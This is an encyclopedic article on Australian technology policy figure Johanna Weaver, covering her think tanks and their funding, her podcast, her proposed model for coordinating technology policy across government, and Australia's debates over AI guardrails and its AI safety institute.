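# Johanna Weaver on Australian AI governance and technology policy

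## Weaver's career and the two policy organisations

Johanna Weaver is an Australian lawyer and former diplomat who works on technology policy, meaning the laws, public bodies and processes governments use to shape digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). Weaver led Australia's cyber negotiations at the United Nations until June 2021 and founded the Tech Policy Design Centre (TPDC) at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra that year. ANU withdrew the centre's funding in late 2024. In January 2025, Weaver, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Sunita Kumar launched an independent non-profit successor, the Tech Policy Design Institute (TPDi), which Weaver has led since.

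Weaver's work there concerns how ministers and regulators should coordinate on technology, which rules should apply to AI, and how much influence Australia can have over AI that other countries build. Both organisations also publish work by other people, so a report from the institute doesn't necessarily reflect Weaver's opinion. The institute may also not be responsible for a government decision that resembles one of its proposals, because the government has many other advisers.

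### From litigation to cyber diplomacy

Johanna Weaver told auDA, the administrator of Australia's .au internet domain, in late 2021 that she would have laughed if anyone had predicted her career fifteen years earlier. She started as a commercial litigator and then became a diplomat. Towards the end of her first posting she picked up *Code 2.0* by Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor who treats software design as a form of regulation, because what a program permits or blocks can constrain people much as a statute does. The line that stayed with her was Lessig's plea for everyone to understand that "technology is plastic", meaning that people can rebuild it to work differently. Weaver concluded that technology issues are not only technical and that the public need not accept whatever technologists offer, which raised the question of what to do differently.

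The story is neat and was told years afterwards in a friendly interview, but it fits what came later. When a colleague interviewed Weaver in July 2022 for *Tech Mirror*, the Tech Policy Design Centre's podcast, Lessig's book was the first link listed on the podcast's page. The podcast's description starts from the same idea, that humans make technology and so can make it differently.

Weaver later led the Cyber Affairs Branch of the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, where she worked closely with Australia's first ambassador for cyber affairs, according to Policy Forum's short biography, *Johanna Weaver*. In her last government role, she was Australia's independent expert and lead cyber negotiator at the UN, in talks on how the existing rules between states apply in cyberspace. She told auDA that the job put her in contact with senior people from governments and companies around the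 world. She said countries of every size were struggling with technology that changed faster than the systems meant to govern it, and societies bore the harm that built up as a result. She founded the centre for this reason.

### Designing policy at ANU

The centre's agenda extended beyond cyber security, its founder's background. In *Former diplomat to head ANU tech policy centre*, InnovationAus's report of the 2021 announcement, Weaver complained that Australians talked mostly about which states might be hacking them, which she called a significant challenge but "just one of many". She also pointed to technology-facilitated abuse of women and the use of COVID check-in data to investigate alleged crimes, both in the news the previous week. ANU gave the centre four themes (people, power, democracy and data) and expected it to work with the university's schools of law, cybernetics, engineering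 and regulation.

The word "design" in the centre's name had two meanings. It meant treating policymaking as a craft, with methods that people can study and improve, and it also meant "co-design", or working out policy with the officials, companies and civil society groups it would affect. A project from the centre's first years shows both. Giggacher's *New kit to deliver better tech policy* describes a Tech Policy Design Kit that the centre planned to write with the Digital Technology Taskforce in the Prime Minister's department and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group. The kit was to set a baseline for good practice, with principles, a process, and separate modules for government, industry and civil society. Weaver presented the partnership as a sign of joint commitment. A sceptic could call it a conflict of interest, because the industry's lobby was to help write the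 guide to making policy about the industry, though whether it was one would depend on what the finished modules recommended. The first module was due within months, but ANU did not include the kit among the highlights it listed when it reviewed the pilot in 2024.

That list included two research reports on coordinating technology policy across government, both with Weaver as lead author, and the launch of a Parliamentary Friends of Tech Policy group. It also included the Tech Policy Atlas, an open database of technology laws and policy documents from around the world. According to ANU Reporter's *World-leading atlas puts global tech policy on the map*, a major expansion took the atlas from 3,000 records to more than 5,000 and from 36 jurisdictions to 72, including every country in the Indo-Pacific. Anyone could submit a record, and the centre's researchers reviewed submissions daily. The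 atlas is probably the easiest of the centre's products to value without sharing any of Weaver's views, because an official drafting a privacy rule can use it to see what other countries have done.

The centre later moved into teaching. Weaver told Women Love Tech in early 2024 that most people in technology policy had reached it by a "circuitous route" through law or some other field, and that nowhere in Australia taught it as a career. The centre planned four short professional modules for 2024 and four for 2025, with a master's course possible after that. Weaver wanted the courses to bring together Canberra public servants, the staff who handle government relations for large technology companies, and the technologists who build the products. Each course would take an issue in the news, such as Australia's policy on misinformation, and have students role-play government or industry. The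 courses would concentrate on frameworks for analysing a new technology, because Weaver thought no classroom could keep up with the regulations. The centre also applied co-design to its own curriculum, and in March 2024 it asked its podcast listeners to fill in a survey on what the courses should cover.

### Permanent status, closure and relaunch

Accounts of when the centre began disagree. ANU Reporter's *ANU invests in national tech policy capability* dates the pilot to September 2022, and How repeats the date in *Tech Policy Design Centre proves its worth to ANU*. But the centre had started work before then, releasing its first podcast episode on 3 December 2021 and its first research report in May 2022. September 2022 may mark a formal step inside the university, or the year may be an error for 2021, when ANU announced the centre and Weaver took charge.

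The end of the pilot is clearer. ANU (2024) announced on 7 February that the centre was now permanent, with a home in the College of Law. A nine-member Independent Advisory Board met for the first time that day. It included:

- Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, who is Australia's online safety regulator
- Rod Sims, former chair of the competition regulator
- Tobias Feakin, former ambassador for cyber affairs
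- Kate Pounder, former chief executive of the Tech Council
- David Masters, head of global policy at the Australian software company Atlassian
- Brett Solomon of the digital rights group Access Now

The other three came from the national science agency CSIRO and from ANU itself.

The centre's permanent status lasted less than a year. ANU faced a $250 million operating deficit and in October 2024 announced that up to 600 jobs might go. Capital Brief's *ANU axes tech policy centre as financial troubles bite* then reported that staff at the centre had learned it would close at the end of the month. Brookes, in *Funding cuts rip through ANU innovation initiatives*, lists it among the initiatives hit by a $55 million cut to innovation funding. Writing about a different centre, one for data science, Brookes explains that ANU had long supported cutting-edge projects out of discretionary money. This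 suggests why permanent status gave the tech policy centre so little protection, since the university could still stop funding it. Weaver called the closure the "end of a chapter" and insisted that the work would continue elsewhere.

The institute launched in Canberra on 20 January 2025, with Weaver as chief executive, Hawkins as chief strategy officer and Kumar as chief operating officer (Issa, 2025, *Meet the Women Shaping Tech Policy in Australia*). Hawkins had advised cabinet ministers and, according to *Zoe Hawkins*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site, had led digital policy initiatives for Amazon. Kumar was an entrepreneur.

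Six of the original advisory board's nine members took roles at the institute. Information Age lists Pounder, Feakin and Masters on its board, and Solomon, Sims and Inman Grant among its special advisers. Two of the advisers were new: Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who disclosed the company's internal research. Both had been guests on Weaver's podcast in 2024. The plans for teaching also continued. The Australian Computer Society (ACS), the professional body for technology workers, said part of its support would go towards courses for technology policymakers.

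### Who pays

The centre received company funding almost from the beginning. Before it opened, iTnews' *ANU to set up a tech policy design centre* described its purpose as helping to keep "big tech" in check. Microsoft sponsored the centre's first report, and the company's director of corporate affairs, Belinda Dennett, welcomed the findings in ANU Reporter's *Major report calls for new tech regulation model*. ANU Reporter's *Better coordination of tech policy urgently needed* credits the second report to "generous support from ANU and Microsoft", just above a paragraph that describes the centre as nonpartisan and independent. In a smaller arrangement in 2024, auDA, the domain administrator, engaged the centre under a services agreement to help stage a technology showcase, which ANU's *Tech Futures 2024* records as a research project.

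The institute has no university backing and depends on outside contributors, who pay into a Tech Policy Design Fund. Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025) names nine: the federal finance and industry departments, ACS, and six technology companies (Atlassian, Microsoft, Salesforce, Adobe, Amazon and Apple).

The objection is that these companies have a large stake in how Australia regulates privacy, competition and AI, and they are paying for research on how Australia should regulate them. Even if no funder dictates a finding, an institute that needs its contributors to renew their funding may gradually avoid questions that upset them, or soften its criticism.

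Weaver's reply, given to Startup Daily, is that the institute draws on government, industry, philanthropy and charities, and that this "safeguards our independence by preventing capture by any single group". This mix does help against pressure from a single funder. If Microsoft disliked a report and left, the institute could carry on, whereas the centre could not be sure of doing so when Microsoft and ANU were the only two supporters credited on a report. The mix helps less against an interest that the funders share. Apple and Amazon compete with each other, but both might prefer lighter duties on technology companies, and adding a seventh company to the six would not change that. Philanthropy and charities would help more. None appeared among the nine names, though the institute had promised a full list of founding members for 10 February 2025.

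Other safeguards could cover the gap, such as publishing how much each contributor gives, capping any one share, and barring funders from choosing topics or seeing drafts. The launch coverage names the funders but not the amounts, and mentions no editorial rule of this kind. The institute may well have one, but Weaver's public case in January 2025 relied only on the mix of funders. The institute has been good at disclosing who funds it from the start, but it is much less clear what that funding entitles them to.

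The institute's ties to its funders go beyond money. Masters sits on its board while his employer, Atlassian, contributes to the fund. The government is also both a funder and the maker of rules that the institute studies, so the institute could face pressure to please it too. The department of Tim Ayres, the industry minister, is a founding contributor, and Ayres spoke at the fund's launch event in Sydney, hosted by Salesforce. In *Speech at Tech Policy Design Institute Fund launch*, he urged Australia to "lean in hard" to AI and praised the institute as a source of evidence for policymakers.

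### The Tech Mirror podcast

Weaver reaches the public most regularly through a podcast, which began in December 2021 as *Talking Tech Policy* and became *Tech Mirror* in July 2022. Its standing question is how to ensure that technology makes people's lives better, and its stated aim is to equip listeners to join policy debates usually limited to specialists. The early audience was small, with 12,300 downloads across 41 episodes on the podcast's first host site, or about 300 per episode. The makeup of the audience may matter more than its size, since the guests include people who write and enforce the rules.

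The guest list is broad. TuneIn's directory of *Tech Mirror* episodes from late 2023 onwards includes lawyers from the International Committee of the Red Cross on the rules of cyber warfare, Angie Abdilla on Indigenous knowledge and AI, and Australia's cyber ambassador on attributing attacks to China. Several guests are sharp critics of the industry. Haugen discussed how outsiders could hold social media companies to account, and Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology argued for using legal liability to make companies build safer products. Guests from industry include the Tech Council's head of policy and Masters. In 2026 Weaver ran a series of episodes on technology and geopolitics, and CastFox's *Tech Mirror* page lists a May episode with a full speech by Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, on the government's plans for AI.

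The most ambitious production so far is *Australia vs Social Media*, a five-part series of just under three hours that Weaver wrote and narrated. In November 2024 parliament had passed a law, the first of its kind in the world, requiring social media platforms to keep out children under 16. The series came out between 10 and 26 November 2025, shortly before the law took effect on 10 December. The first part covers the evidence of harm and why experts disagree about it. It features the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, and Amanda Third, who co-directs a research centre on young people at Western Sydney University. The second covers the politics of how the bill passed despite experts' reservations. The third explains what the law requires and of whom, and the fourth explains what parents and teenagers can expect when it takes effect. The last covers what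 the government should do next: privacy reform, a ban on unfair trading practices, competition codes, and a "digital duty of care", a general legal obligation on platforms to keep users safe.

The series is a small test of the worry about funders, and it does not read like the work of an institute afraid of its sponsors. Its trailer says that Australians are "rightly" starting to demand more from technology companies, and its closing agenda would put new duties on several of them. Criticising social media might seem to carry little risk for the institute, since Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was not among its nine named contributors. But Amazon was, and the notes to the third part link to the regulator's decision that the law also covers Amazon's streaming service, Twitch.

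If anything, the series leans towards the regulators. Of its ten featured guests, three hold senior posts at regulators and none works for a social media company. Inman Grant, whose office enforces the age limit, appears in all five parts and is also one of the institute's special advisers. The episode notes do not record whether Weaver supports the age limit.

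## A model for coordinating technology policy across government

No single Australian minister or regulator is responsible for technology. Different parts of government handle privacy, cyber security, online safety and competition, and a change in one area can undo work in another. Weaver's main proposal at the centre was the coordination model, a set of formal links that would make these parts of government consult one another earlier without changing their powers.

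Weaver and Sarah O'Connor, a researcher at the centre, developed the model in two reports, *Tending the Tech-Ecosystem* (May 2022) and *Cultivating Coordination* (February 2023). Bennett Moses (2024), a legal scholar, later referred a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into AI to both reports in *Answers to Questions on Notice*. Her referral was sympathetic, since the 2022 report drew on her research and she had reviewed the 2023 report before publication.

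### No support for a "super regulator"

For *Tending the Tech-Ecosystem*, the centre interviewed 32 heads and senior staff of regulators, government departments, companies and civil society groups in March 2022. Interviews lasted about an hour, and the centre promised not to attribute remarks so that people would speak frankly. It also commissioned outside specialists to describe how other places regulate technology. The resulting comparison covers 14 jurisdictions, including Australia.

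None of the 32 wanted a single "super tech regulator". They preferred to give existing regulators more skills and money and to hold them to account more openly. They agreed that new technologies might require new legal powers, but disagreed about whether those powers should go to new specialist bodies or existing ones.

Their main worry was that a super regulator would only move the problem. It would bring technologists together but separate them from the competition lawyers and privacy specialists whose knowledge they need. Existing regulators would need to coordinate less with each other on technology, but they would all have to coordinate with the new one.

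The unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the interviewees worked for bodies that stood to lose powers to a super regulator, and others worked for companies that it would have regulated. Microsoft paid for the research, but its wishes don't obviously explain the result. Only a month earlier, its president, Brad Smith, had publicly asked whether a digital regulatory commission might be better than amending laws one by one. Weaver and O'Connor quoted him and still recommended against a single regulator.

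None of the 14 jurisdictions in the international comparison had a super regulator, which also weighed against creating one. The comparison was less helpful on what to do instead, because only China, Japan and South Korea had a formal mechanism linking technology regulators with the departments that write policy. Nine months later, Weaver and O'Connor listed the South Korean body as "presumed defunct".

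On 11 March 2022, while the interviews were under way, Australia's competition, media, privacy and online safety regulators announced the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), where they share information about search engines, social media, online marketplaces and similar services. Their deputy heads met every two months, and the chair rotated every six months. DP-REG had no budget of its own and no members from policy departments, and its terms excluded cyber security. Interviewees welcomed it, but most saw it as only a beginning.

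### The 2022 model and its critics

The first version of the coordination model had seven bodies. A cabinet committee led by the Prime Minister sat at the top and had authority to make decisions. The other six could only advise or coordinate. They were a council of department and agency heads, separate boards for policymakers and regulators, a forum of 25 people from industry and civil society, a panel of experts on call, and a secretariat. A full-time independent chair, or "Chief Technologist", would lead the council and the secretariat.

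Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, summed up the diagram of the model as "it's complicated". But the firm defended the design, arguing that digital technology now affects every part of government and that a super regulator only seems simpler.

Weaver hoped that whoever won the May 2022 election would adopt the model quickly. At the launch, which InnovationAus covered, two panellists questioned whether technology was a separate field. Kate Pounder of the Tech Council said that every regulator in the economy has to deal with technology, including those for foreign investment and vocational education. Rod Sims, the former competition regulator, warned that an industry that insists it is different may invite special rules.

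Weaver answered that technology is unique, but no more so than construction or finance. Regulators have had decades to learn how those sectors work, while technology regulators are just starting. This implies that the model is temporary, and in the 2023 report Weaver described it as a "stepping stone" towards a time when technology regulation is simply regulation.

### The 2023 model, part by part

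The centre then consulted more widely, in Australia and with partner organisations in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Singapore, asking first how to simplify the model. *Cultivating Coordination* also added examples of the problem. It argued that Australia's 2018 law on encrypted communications had addressed a security problem but harmed local companies and human rights. The government had also proposed an online privacy code and new privacy penalties while it was still reviewing the whole Privacy Act, yet the law still had gaps on facial recognition.

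The revised model has four main bodies.

The Prime Minister would chair a ministerial meeting every month, or as needed before cabinet met. The members would be the ministers on cabinet's national security and spending committees, the industry and science minister, and any other minister with a proposal to discuss. They would discuss proposals before cabinet considered them, set shared priorities, and assign each policy a clear owner. Officials would then schedule related proposals for the same cabinet meeting so that ministers decided on them together.

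**The Tech Policy Council** would be a quarterly meeting of department heads and the regulators in DP-REG, led by the head of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). It would receive proposals that cross portfolios, give ministers coordinated advice, and later evaluate whether the policies had worked. It would not discuss enforcement cases, to protect the regulators' independence.

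**The Tech Policy Coordination Office.** A new deputy secretary would run the office from PM&C or another central department, with a small permanent staff and officials on two-year secondments from each council member. It would take enquiries from companies, academics and civil society and refer them to the right department. It would also look for emerging issues, advise departments on policy design and run three services:

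- a public register of every active technology proposal, with its aim, consultation dates and a contact
- open forums on particular subjects
- a directory of experts, with published reports on how often government used them

**The Tech Regulators Forum** would be an enlarged DP-REG, covering all technology and not only digital platforms. The corporate and prudential regulators would join the original four, and the central bank and Treasury would attend when an item affected them. Agency heads would meet quarterly to discuss overlapping duties and enforcement problems, and would try to agree on consistent enforcement and simpler reporting for companies. The cyber security regulator would still have no permanent seat but could attend by invitation.

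The main changes from 2022 were these:

| Part | 2022 model | 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Cabinet committee with power to decide | Meeting that prepares proposals for cabinet |
| Senior officials | Council under an independent chair, plus a policy board | Council under the head of PM&C |
| Regulators | Monthly board | Quarterly forum built on DP-REG |
| Support | Secretariat under the independent chair | Office in a central department, under a deputy secretary |
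| Outsiders | Forum of 25 appointed members and an expert panel | Open forums and an expert directory |

Simplicity and cost probably explain most of the changes. The 2023 version attaches each body to something that already exists, and only the deputy secretary's position needs new money. Weaver pointed out that the budget was tight and called the model "largely cost neutral". But the changes also removed the independent chair and the only body with power to make decisions.

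### A digital identity proposal under both systems

Suppose the finance minister proposes a digital identity scheme that lets people prove who they are online without sending copies of their passports. The scheme has to keep some record of each check. Cyber security officials might want to keep detailed records for years to trace fraud. Privacy officials might want the records deleted within days, because they would show where people bank, rent and see doctors, and could be a target for thieves.

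Under the arrangements Weaver and O'Connor described, one committee of senior officials would consider the identity scheme, another would consider cyber security, and privacy reform would take a third route. Each proposal would have its own minister and could reach a different cabinet committee. The finance department could consult the other departments, but no step in the process would bring the three proposals together. If the conflict over records emerged only after parliament had passed new privacy rules, the government would have to redesign the scheme or amend the law.

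Under the 2023 model, the finance department would enter the scheme in the public register and so learn of the open consultations on privacy and cyber security. The coordination office would put the departments in touch. At the council, the privacy commissioner and the department heads could compare options, such as keeping only the records of suspicious checks. The ministerial meeting would discuss anything the council had not settled, and all three proposals would go to cabinet on the same day.

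Federal and state ministers responsible for data and digital services discussed digital identity on 24 February 2023, three days after the centre published its model. Clare O'Neil, the cyber security minister, also attended, according to the Department of Finance's *Data and Digital Ministers Meeting Communiqué* (2023). Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus, whose department was reviewing the Privacy Act, joined the ministers at a meeting in June (Department of Finance, 2023). Ministers agreed that a national approach in which different identity systems work together was important, and the federal government planned to publish draft legislation later that year.

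So ministers for all three interests met before the draft law came out, which weakens the claim that government developed these policies in isolation. The case for formal links remains, because the meeting was a forum for federal and state cooperation, not a step in the cabinet process. O'Neil and Dreyfus were additional attendees, and a less attentive government might not have included them.

### A "tech czar" or a digital ministry

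In *Catalysing a new era of an Australian tech policy*, an InnovationAus opinion article published with the 2023 report, Weaver argued against centralising technology policy. In Weaver's view, privacy, cyber security and digital identity each need particular expertise that rightly sits in different portfolios, and a "tech czar" would just create two new silos, "tech" and "the rest".

The centre's research supports this less directly than it supports the case against a super regulator. The interviewees answered a question about regulators, which enforce rules, not about a minister who would propose them. An industry association was already calling for a digital "super minister" in 2022. Weaver and O'Connor replied in a note to their first report, taking a milder position than Weaver does in her article. They said such a minister could be an important member of the cabinet committee but couldn't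 replace it, because technology policy is wider than any one portfolio.

In 2024 a parliamentary committee recommended the opposite, a digital affairs ministry. The attraction is accountability. A 2023 Senate inquiry, whose conclusions appear in Parliament of Australia's *The way forward*, had asked DP-REG's members which of them protects people who keep paying for subscriptions they don't use, and they could not name an agency. Senator David Shoebridge suggested the real problem was the lack of a lead agency. The deputy privacy commissioner, Elizabeth Hampton, disagreed and said each regulator brings a different and useful perspective. Creina Chapman of the media regulator said any gap was in the law, not among the regulators.

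Chapman's point is a problem for both sides, because neither a forum nor a ministry can enforce a law on unused subscriptions if none exists. A digital minister could at least be responsible for proposing one. Under the coordination model, someone would first have to notice the gap and then persuade a busy minister to take responsibility for it.

Whether a ministry would create the silos Weaver objects to depends on which responsibilities it took over. If it took privacy law from the Attorney-General, it would control rules that also bind hospitals, landlords and banks, so the boundary problem would be real. If it only coordinated policy, it would be similar to the centre's coordination office but with a minister in charge, and the objection about silos would be much weaker.

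Disputes between ministers are a harder test for the model. If a dispute arises because one department does not know what another is planning, a register and a regular meeting may be enough to resolve it. But ministers might understand each other's positions and still disagree, for example over how long to keep identity records. More information won't end that kind of dispute, and the council could only advise on it.

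The centre's own research contains mixed evidence on whether coordination works without legal powers. Australia's Council of Financial Regulators has no such powers, yet the central bank, two financial regulators and Treasury use it to plan for crises and harmonise their requirements. Its example suggests that senior people who meet often and share a goal can achieve a good deal without them. But a case study by Jensen Sass in the 2022 report describes problems with coordinating biotechnology regulation in the United States. A draft framework in 1984 set up a coordinating committee across five agencies. The agencies applied the framework inconsistently, companies looked for the easiest route to approval, and some agencies approved uses that others had banned. The final version in 1986 added a rule for naming a lead agency when a product fell under more than one.

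The 2023 model has something similar, because the ministerial meeting is supposed to make clear who owns each policy. The Prime Minister chairs it and can usually end an argument between ministers. A Prime Minister can do that already, but the model adds a regular occasion to do it early. However, it requires a dozen or more of the busiest people in government to meet every month. A related weakness is that the coordination office would depend on its members to split its running costs and lend it staff. If a department lost interest, the only safeguard on the budget would be a request that members not withhold approval unreasonably.

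A digital minister would face much the same limit, since one cabinet minister cannot overrule another. So Weaver is probably right that a czar would not solve the problem. The coordination model would solve it only while the Prime Minister kept taking part.

### What parliament and the government did with it

Weaver also took the proposal to Treasury, which was consulting on the competition regulator's plans for digital platforms. The Tech Policy Design Centre's *Submission to Digital Platforms* (2023), a two-page letter signed by Weaver, reported that interviewees preferred strengthening existing regulators and announced the forthcoming model. It dealt with how government organises regulation and took no position on what new duties platforms should have.

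The Senate inquiry gave the model its clearest parliamentary support. The centre made a submission. BSA, a software industry group, recommended considering the model because it would give companies a regular place in discussions. The domain administrator auDA liked that it left existing powers unchanged. The committee's first recommendation, in November 2023, was that the government establish a "digital platforms coordination body", which would not take over the daily work of DP-REG's four members.

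This was a partial win for Weaver. The body would cover only digital platforms, the same limit the centre had criticised in DP-REG's remit. The committee also wanted the body to develop a regulatory framework for the risks of platforms' algorithms, a larger task than the centre had proposed for any coordinating body. The committee doubted that improving existing regulators' skills would be enough alone, although the centre's interviewees had preferred that option.

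A Senate committee cannot compel a government to act, and an opposition senator, Andrew Bragg, signed this report. But the governing party, Labor, was already familiar with the idea. While it was in opposition before the 2022 election, its members on another committee had recommended that the government consider a council of technology regulators modelled on the one for financial regulators.

In 2026 DP-REG still brings together the same four kinds of regulator. The government does not appear to have set up the ministerial meeting, the council or the coordination office in the form Weaver and O'Connor proposed.

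### The Atlas and the design kit

The centre's two tools, the Tech Policy Atlas and the Tech Policy Design Kit, did not depend on the government reorganising. Brookes writes in *Researchers plot world’s tech regulations* that users can sort the Atlas by country, jurisdiction, category and type of document. Its subjects range from AI and cyber security to media literacy. Each record links to the original source and to an archived copy, which is useful when a government moves or deletes a page.

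ANU Reporter dates the Atlas to 2022, but Bushell-Embling (2023), in *ANU researchers publish Tech Policy Atlas*, reported a launch in September 2023. The ANU library keeps a permanent page for the collection, Tech Policy Design Centre's *Global Tech Policy Atlas*. The centre's own researchers were responsible for updating the Atlas, and it is unclear whether anyone has maintained it since the centre closed, so a user in 2026 should check that a law listed there is still in force.

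The design kit, the centre's joint project with the Tech Council and PM&C's Digital Technology Taskforce, reached at least the trial stage. InnovationAus' *Tech Policy Design Kit gets a workshop test run* describes three modules. Two covered the planned principles and process, and the third explained subjects such as AI, quantum computing and semiconductors in plain language. Weaver wanted the kit to be a "common platform" that would give policymakers and the industry a shared vocabulary and make their dealings less frustrating.

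This was a small version of one job the coordination office would have had, advising the whole public service on policy design. Weaver and O'Connor named the taskforce, by then a branch of the department, as one of the existing units the office could build on.

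## AI guardrails, the safety institute and evidence to parliament

Between September 2024 and November 2026, the Australian government proposed binding rules for AI, dropped them, and then promised narrower ones with a regulator to enforce them. Weaver gave her fullest public account of AI regulation before this, in December 2023, when she spoke to Miah Hammond-Errey on *Technology and Security*, a podcast from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney. She had firm views on which harms deserve attention and who should check the companies, but took no position on whether Australia needs an AI Act.

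### Present harms and existential risk

A month before the interview, the British government had hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Much of that year's debate concerned "existential" risks, which threaten humanity's survival. Weaver called these an important part of the conversation, but she wanted more discussion of the ordinary AI systems that people already used, and of harms such as discrimination and bias. She had also just joined an advisory group for myGov, the Australian government's online services portal. She said she hoped to avoid "Robodebt 2.0", a reference to the government scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

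Weaver thought governments should deal with both present harms and existential risks. She argued for starting with present harms, because well-designed rules for them would also give a country most of the tools it needs for existential risks. She also distrusted the labels "short term" and "long term", because ChatGPT had seemed a long-term prospect only a year earlier.

To find out whether a bank's AI system discriminates when deciding who gets a loan, a regulator needs test results, records of decisions, and someone at the bank who must answer for them. Weaver's argument works to the extent that a regulator could use much the same powers on a company whose model might help criminals break into computer networks.

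But the evidence in the two cases is very different. Regulators can count complaints from people who were refused a loan, but they have no such data for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, made a similar point in a speech on AI safety. He described near-term harms as familiar work for consumer protection and regulation, and frontier risks, those from the most advanced models, as harder because governments may have to act before the evidence is complete. He wanted policy to cover both, but thought they required "different instincts and institutional capability".

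One of Weaver's suggestions supports Charlton here. She pointed out that frontier models need so many chips and so much electricity that governments could identify them by their power use and track the chips, as in traditional arms control. A law against biased lending would never lead to a system for tracking chips. So her claim about the toolkit is more convincing about the powers a regulator needs than about how to find a dangerous model or decide when to act.

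Weaver was most concerned about power held by people and organisations that are not democratically accountable, whether companies or foreign governments. She summed up the Bletchley declaration as an effort to stop technology companies marking "their own homework". She drew the same lesson from the November 2023 dispute between OpenAI's board and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did not want private boards to keep governing such important technology without much more outside oversight.

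### Existing law or an AI Act

The government had opened its consultation, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, in mid-2023. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, thought the discussion paper's "risk-based" approach would fail to match controls to the dangers of particular applications. It also criticised the paper for ignoring new risks to public safety from frontier models.

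Weaver's comments that December were more cautious. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, had said existing laws were largely sufficient but needed some additions. Weaver called it "a bit of a waiting game" and said each of the models other countries had chosen had pros and cons. She wanted any new regulation to include normal democratic protections, such as a right to appeal decisions and oversight of the regulator. She also thought Australia could not take "really dramatic action" on AI alone, because companies would move elsewhere.

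The government's more detailed proposal came in September 2024. Its paper on mandatory guardrails treated AI as high-risk in two situations. One was a use with foreseeable effects on people's rights, health, safety or legal position, or on society more broadly, depending on how severe and widespread the harm could be. The other was a general-purpose model so capable that nobody could foresee all its uses and risks. Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have ten duties:

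1. make someone accountable for compliance
2. identify and reduce risks
3. secure the system and manage its data properly
4. test it before release and monitor it afterwards
5. let a human intervene
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI, its decisions or its content
7. let affected people challenge the outcome
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
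10. undergo assessments to show that they comply

The sixth duty overlaps with the disclosure rules Weaver had mentioned when asked about AI-generated disinformation in elections. She also mentioned truth-in-advertising laws and public education, but found all three "deeply unsatisfactory" and hoped for a technical solution as well.

The paper offered three legal options, which a Tech Council of Australia document sets out. The government could add the guardrails to existing laws as needed, pass a framework law that would adapt existing laws across the economy, or pass a separate AI Act. The first option would be the least disruptive, but it would rely most on departments working together, which was the problem Weaver's coordination model addressed. An AI Act would put the duties in one place but could duplicate privacy, consumer and safety law.

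Weaver does not appear to have said publicly which route she preferred. Her opposition to a single technology regulator doesn't rule out support for an AI Act, since existing regulators could enforce one. In November 2024, a Senate committee on adopting AI recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk uses across the economy.

The consultation on the guardrails lasted a month. In *Taking responsibility*, Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) counted 275 published submissions by 17 October, less than two weeks after the consultation closed. Weaver had complained about this style of consultation the year before. She wondered how many submissions officials properly read, and suggested borrowing from experiments in participatory democracy in Ireland and Taiwan.

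### The National AI Plan drops the guardrails

On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan, which dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing law. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the government promised to update laws and add targeted ones as harms emerged.

The Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025) collected mixed reactions from Australian experts. Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia supported the shift because he thought it almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without including ordinary software. Niloufer Selvadurai, a Macquarie University law academic, thought that building on existing law would help avoid gaps and overlaps. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney argued, in effect, that stretching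 existing laws further was a poor plan because they had already failed to protect the news media and other sectors from digital platforms.

Chahl's objection is strong against a law that covers everything called AI, but weaker against duties attached to particular decisions, such as hiring or lending, which parliament can regulate without defining AI.

Relying on existing law also has a practical drawback. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may have a claim under discrimination law, but she first has to learn that a program was involved. The sixth guardrail would have required the employer to tell her, and the ninth would have preserved the records she needed to prove her case.

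Weaver was not among the experts whose reactions appeared in the first days, and no clear statement from her on the loss of the guardrails has emerged. The Tech Policy Design Institute responded to the plan as a whole. *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) compares the plan with the institute's own assessment of Australia's AI capabilities. The paper is mainly about national capability, and it doesn't establish what Weaver thinks about an AI Act.

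### Support for an AI safety institute

A week before the plan, the government announced an AI safety institute. Australia had committed to one under the Seoul Declaration, a May 2024 international agreement on AI, but had been slow to set it up. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* complained that Australia was the only signatory that had not yet met its commitments.

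Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) lists Weaver's organisation, the Tech Policy Design Institute, among the groups that had called for a safety institute, along with the Business Council of Australia and Electronic Frontiers Australia. The release doesn't explain why Weaver's organisation wanted a safety institute or what functions it wanted the institute to have, and Weaver's own views on these points are also hard to find.

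Other supporters explained their views in more detail. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner quoted by UTS (2025), wanted technical expertise for policymakers, regulators and the agencies introducing AI tools. Two University of Queensland researchers quoted by Australians for AI Safety wanted a narrower body. Michael Noetel wanted its leader to focus on frontier AI and have credibility in Silicon Valley, and Alexander Saeri wanted its mission to centre on severe or catastrophic harm.

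The government built something closer to Santow's version. Ayres (2025) announced that the safety institute would carry out technical assessments, cooperate with other countries and publish research. It began operating in June 2026 inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. According to the department's *AI safety science* page, the institute advises agencies and regulators on AI capabilities, risks and harms, and works with technology companies, the intelligence community and the national science agency.

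The AI Safety Institute's head, Kate Conroy, is a philosopher who previously worked on policies for managing AI risks in the Queensland government. She also kept her position as lead of responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* (2026). The institute could still do serious work on frontier models, but its remit is wider than Saeri wanted and closer to Weaver's position in 2023, when she wanted current and existential risks considered together.

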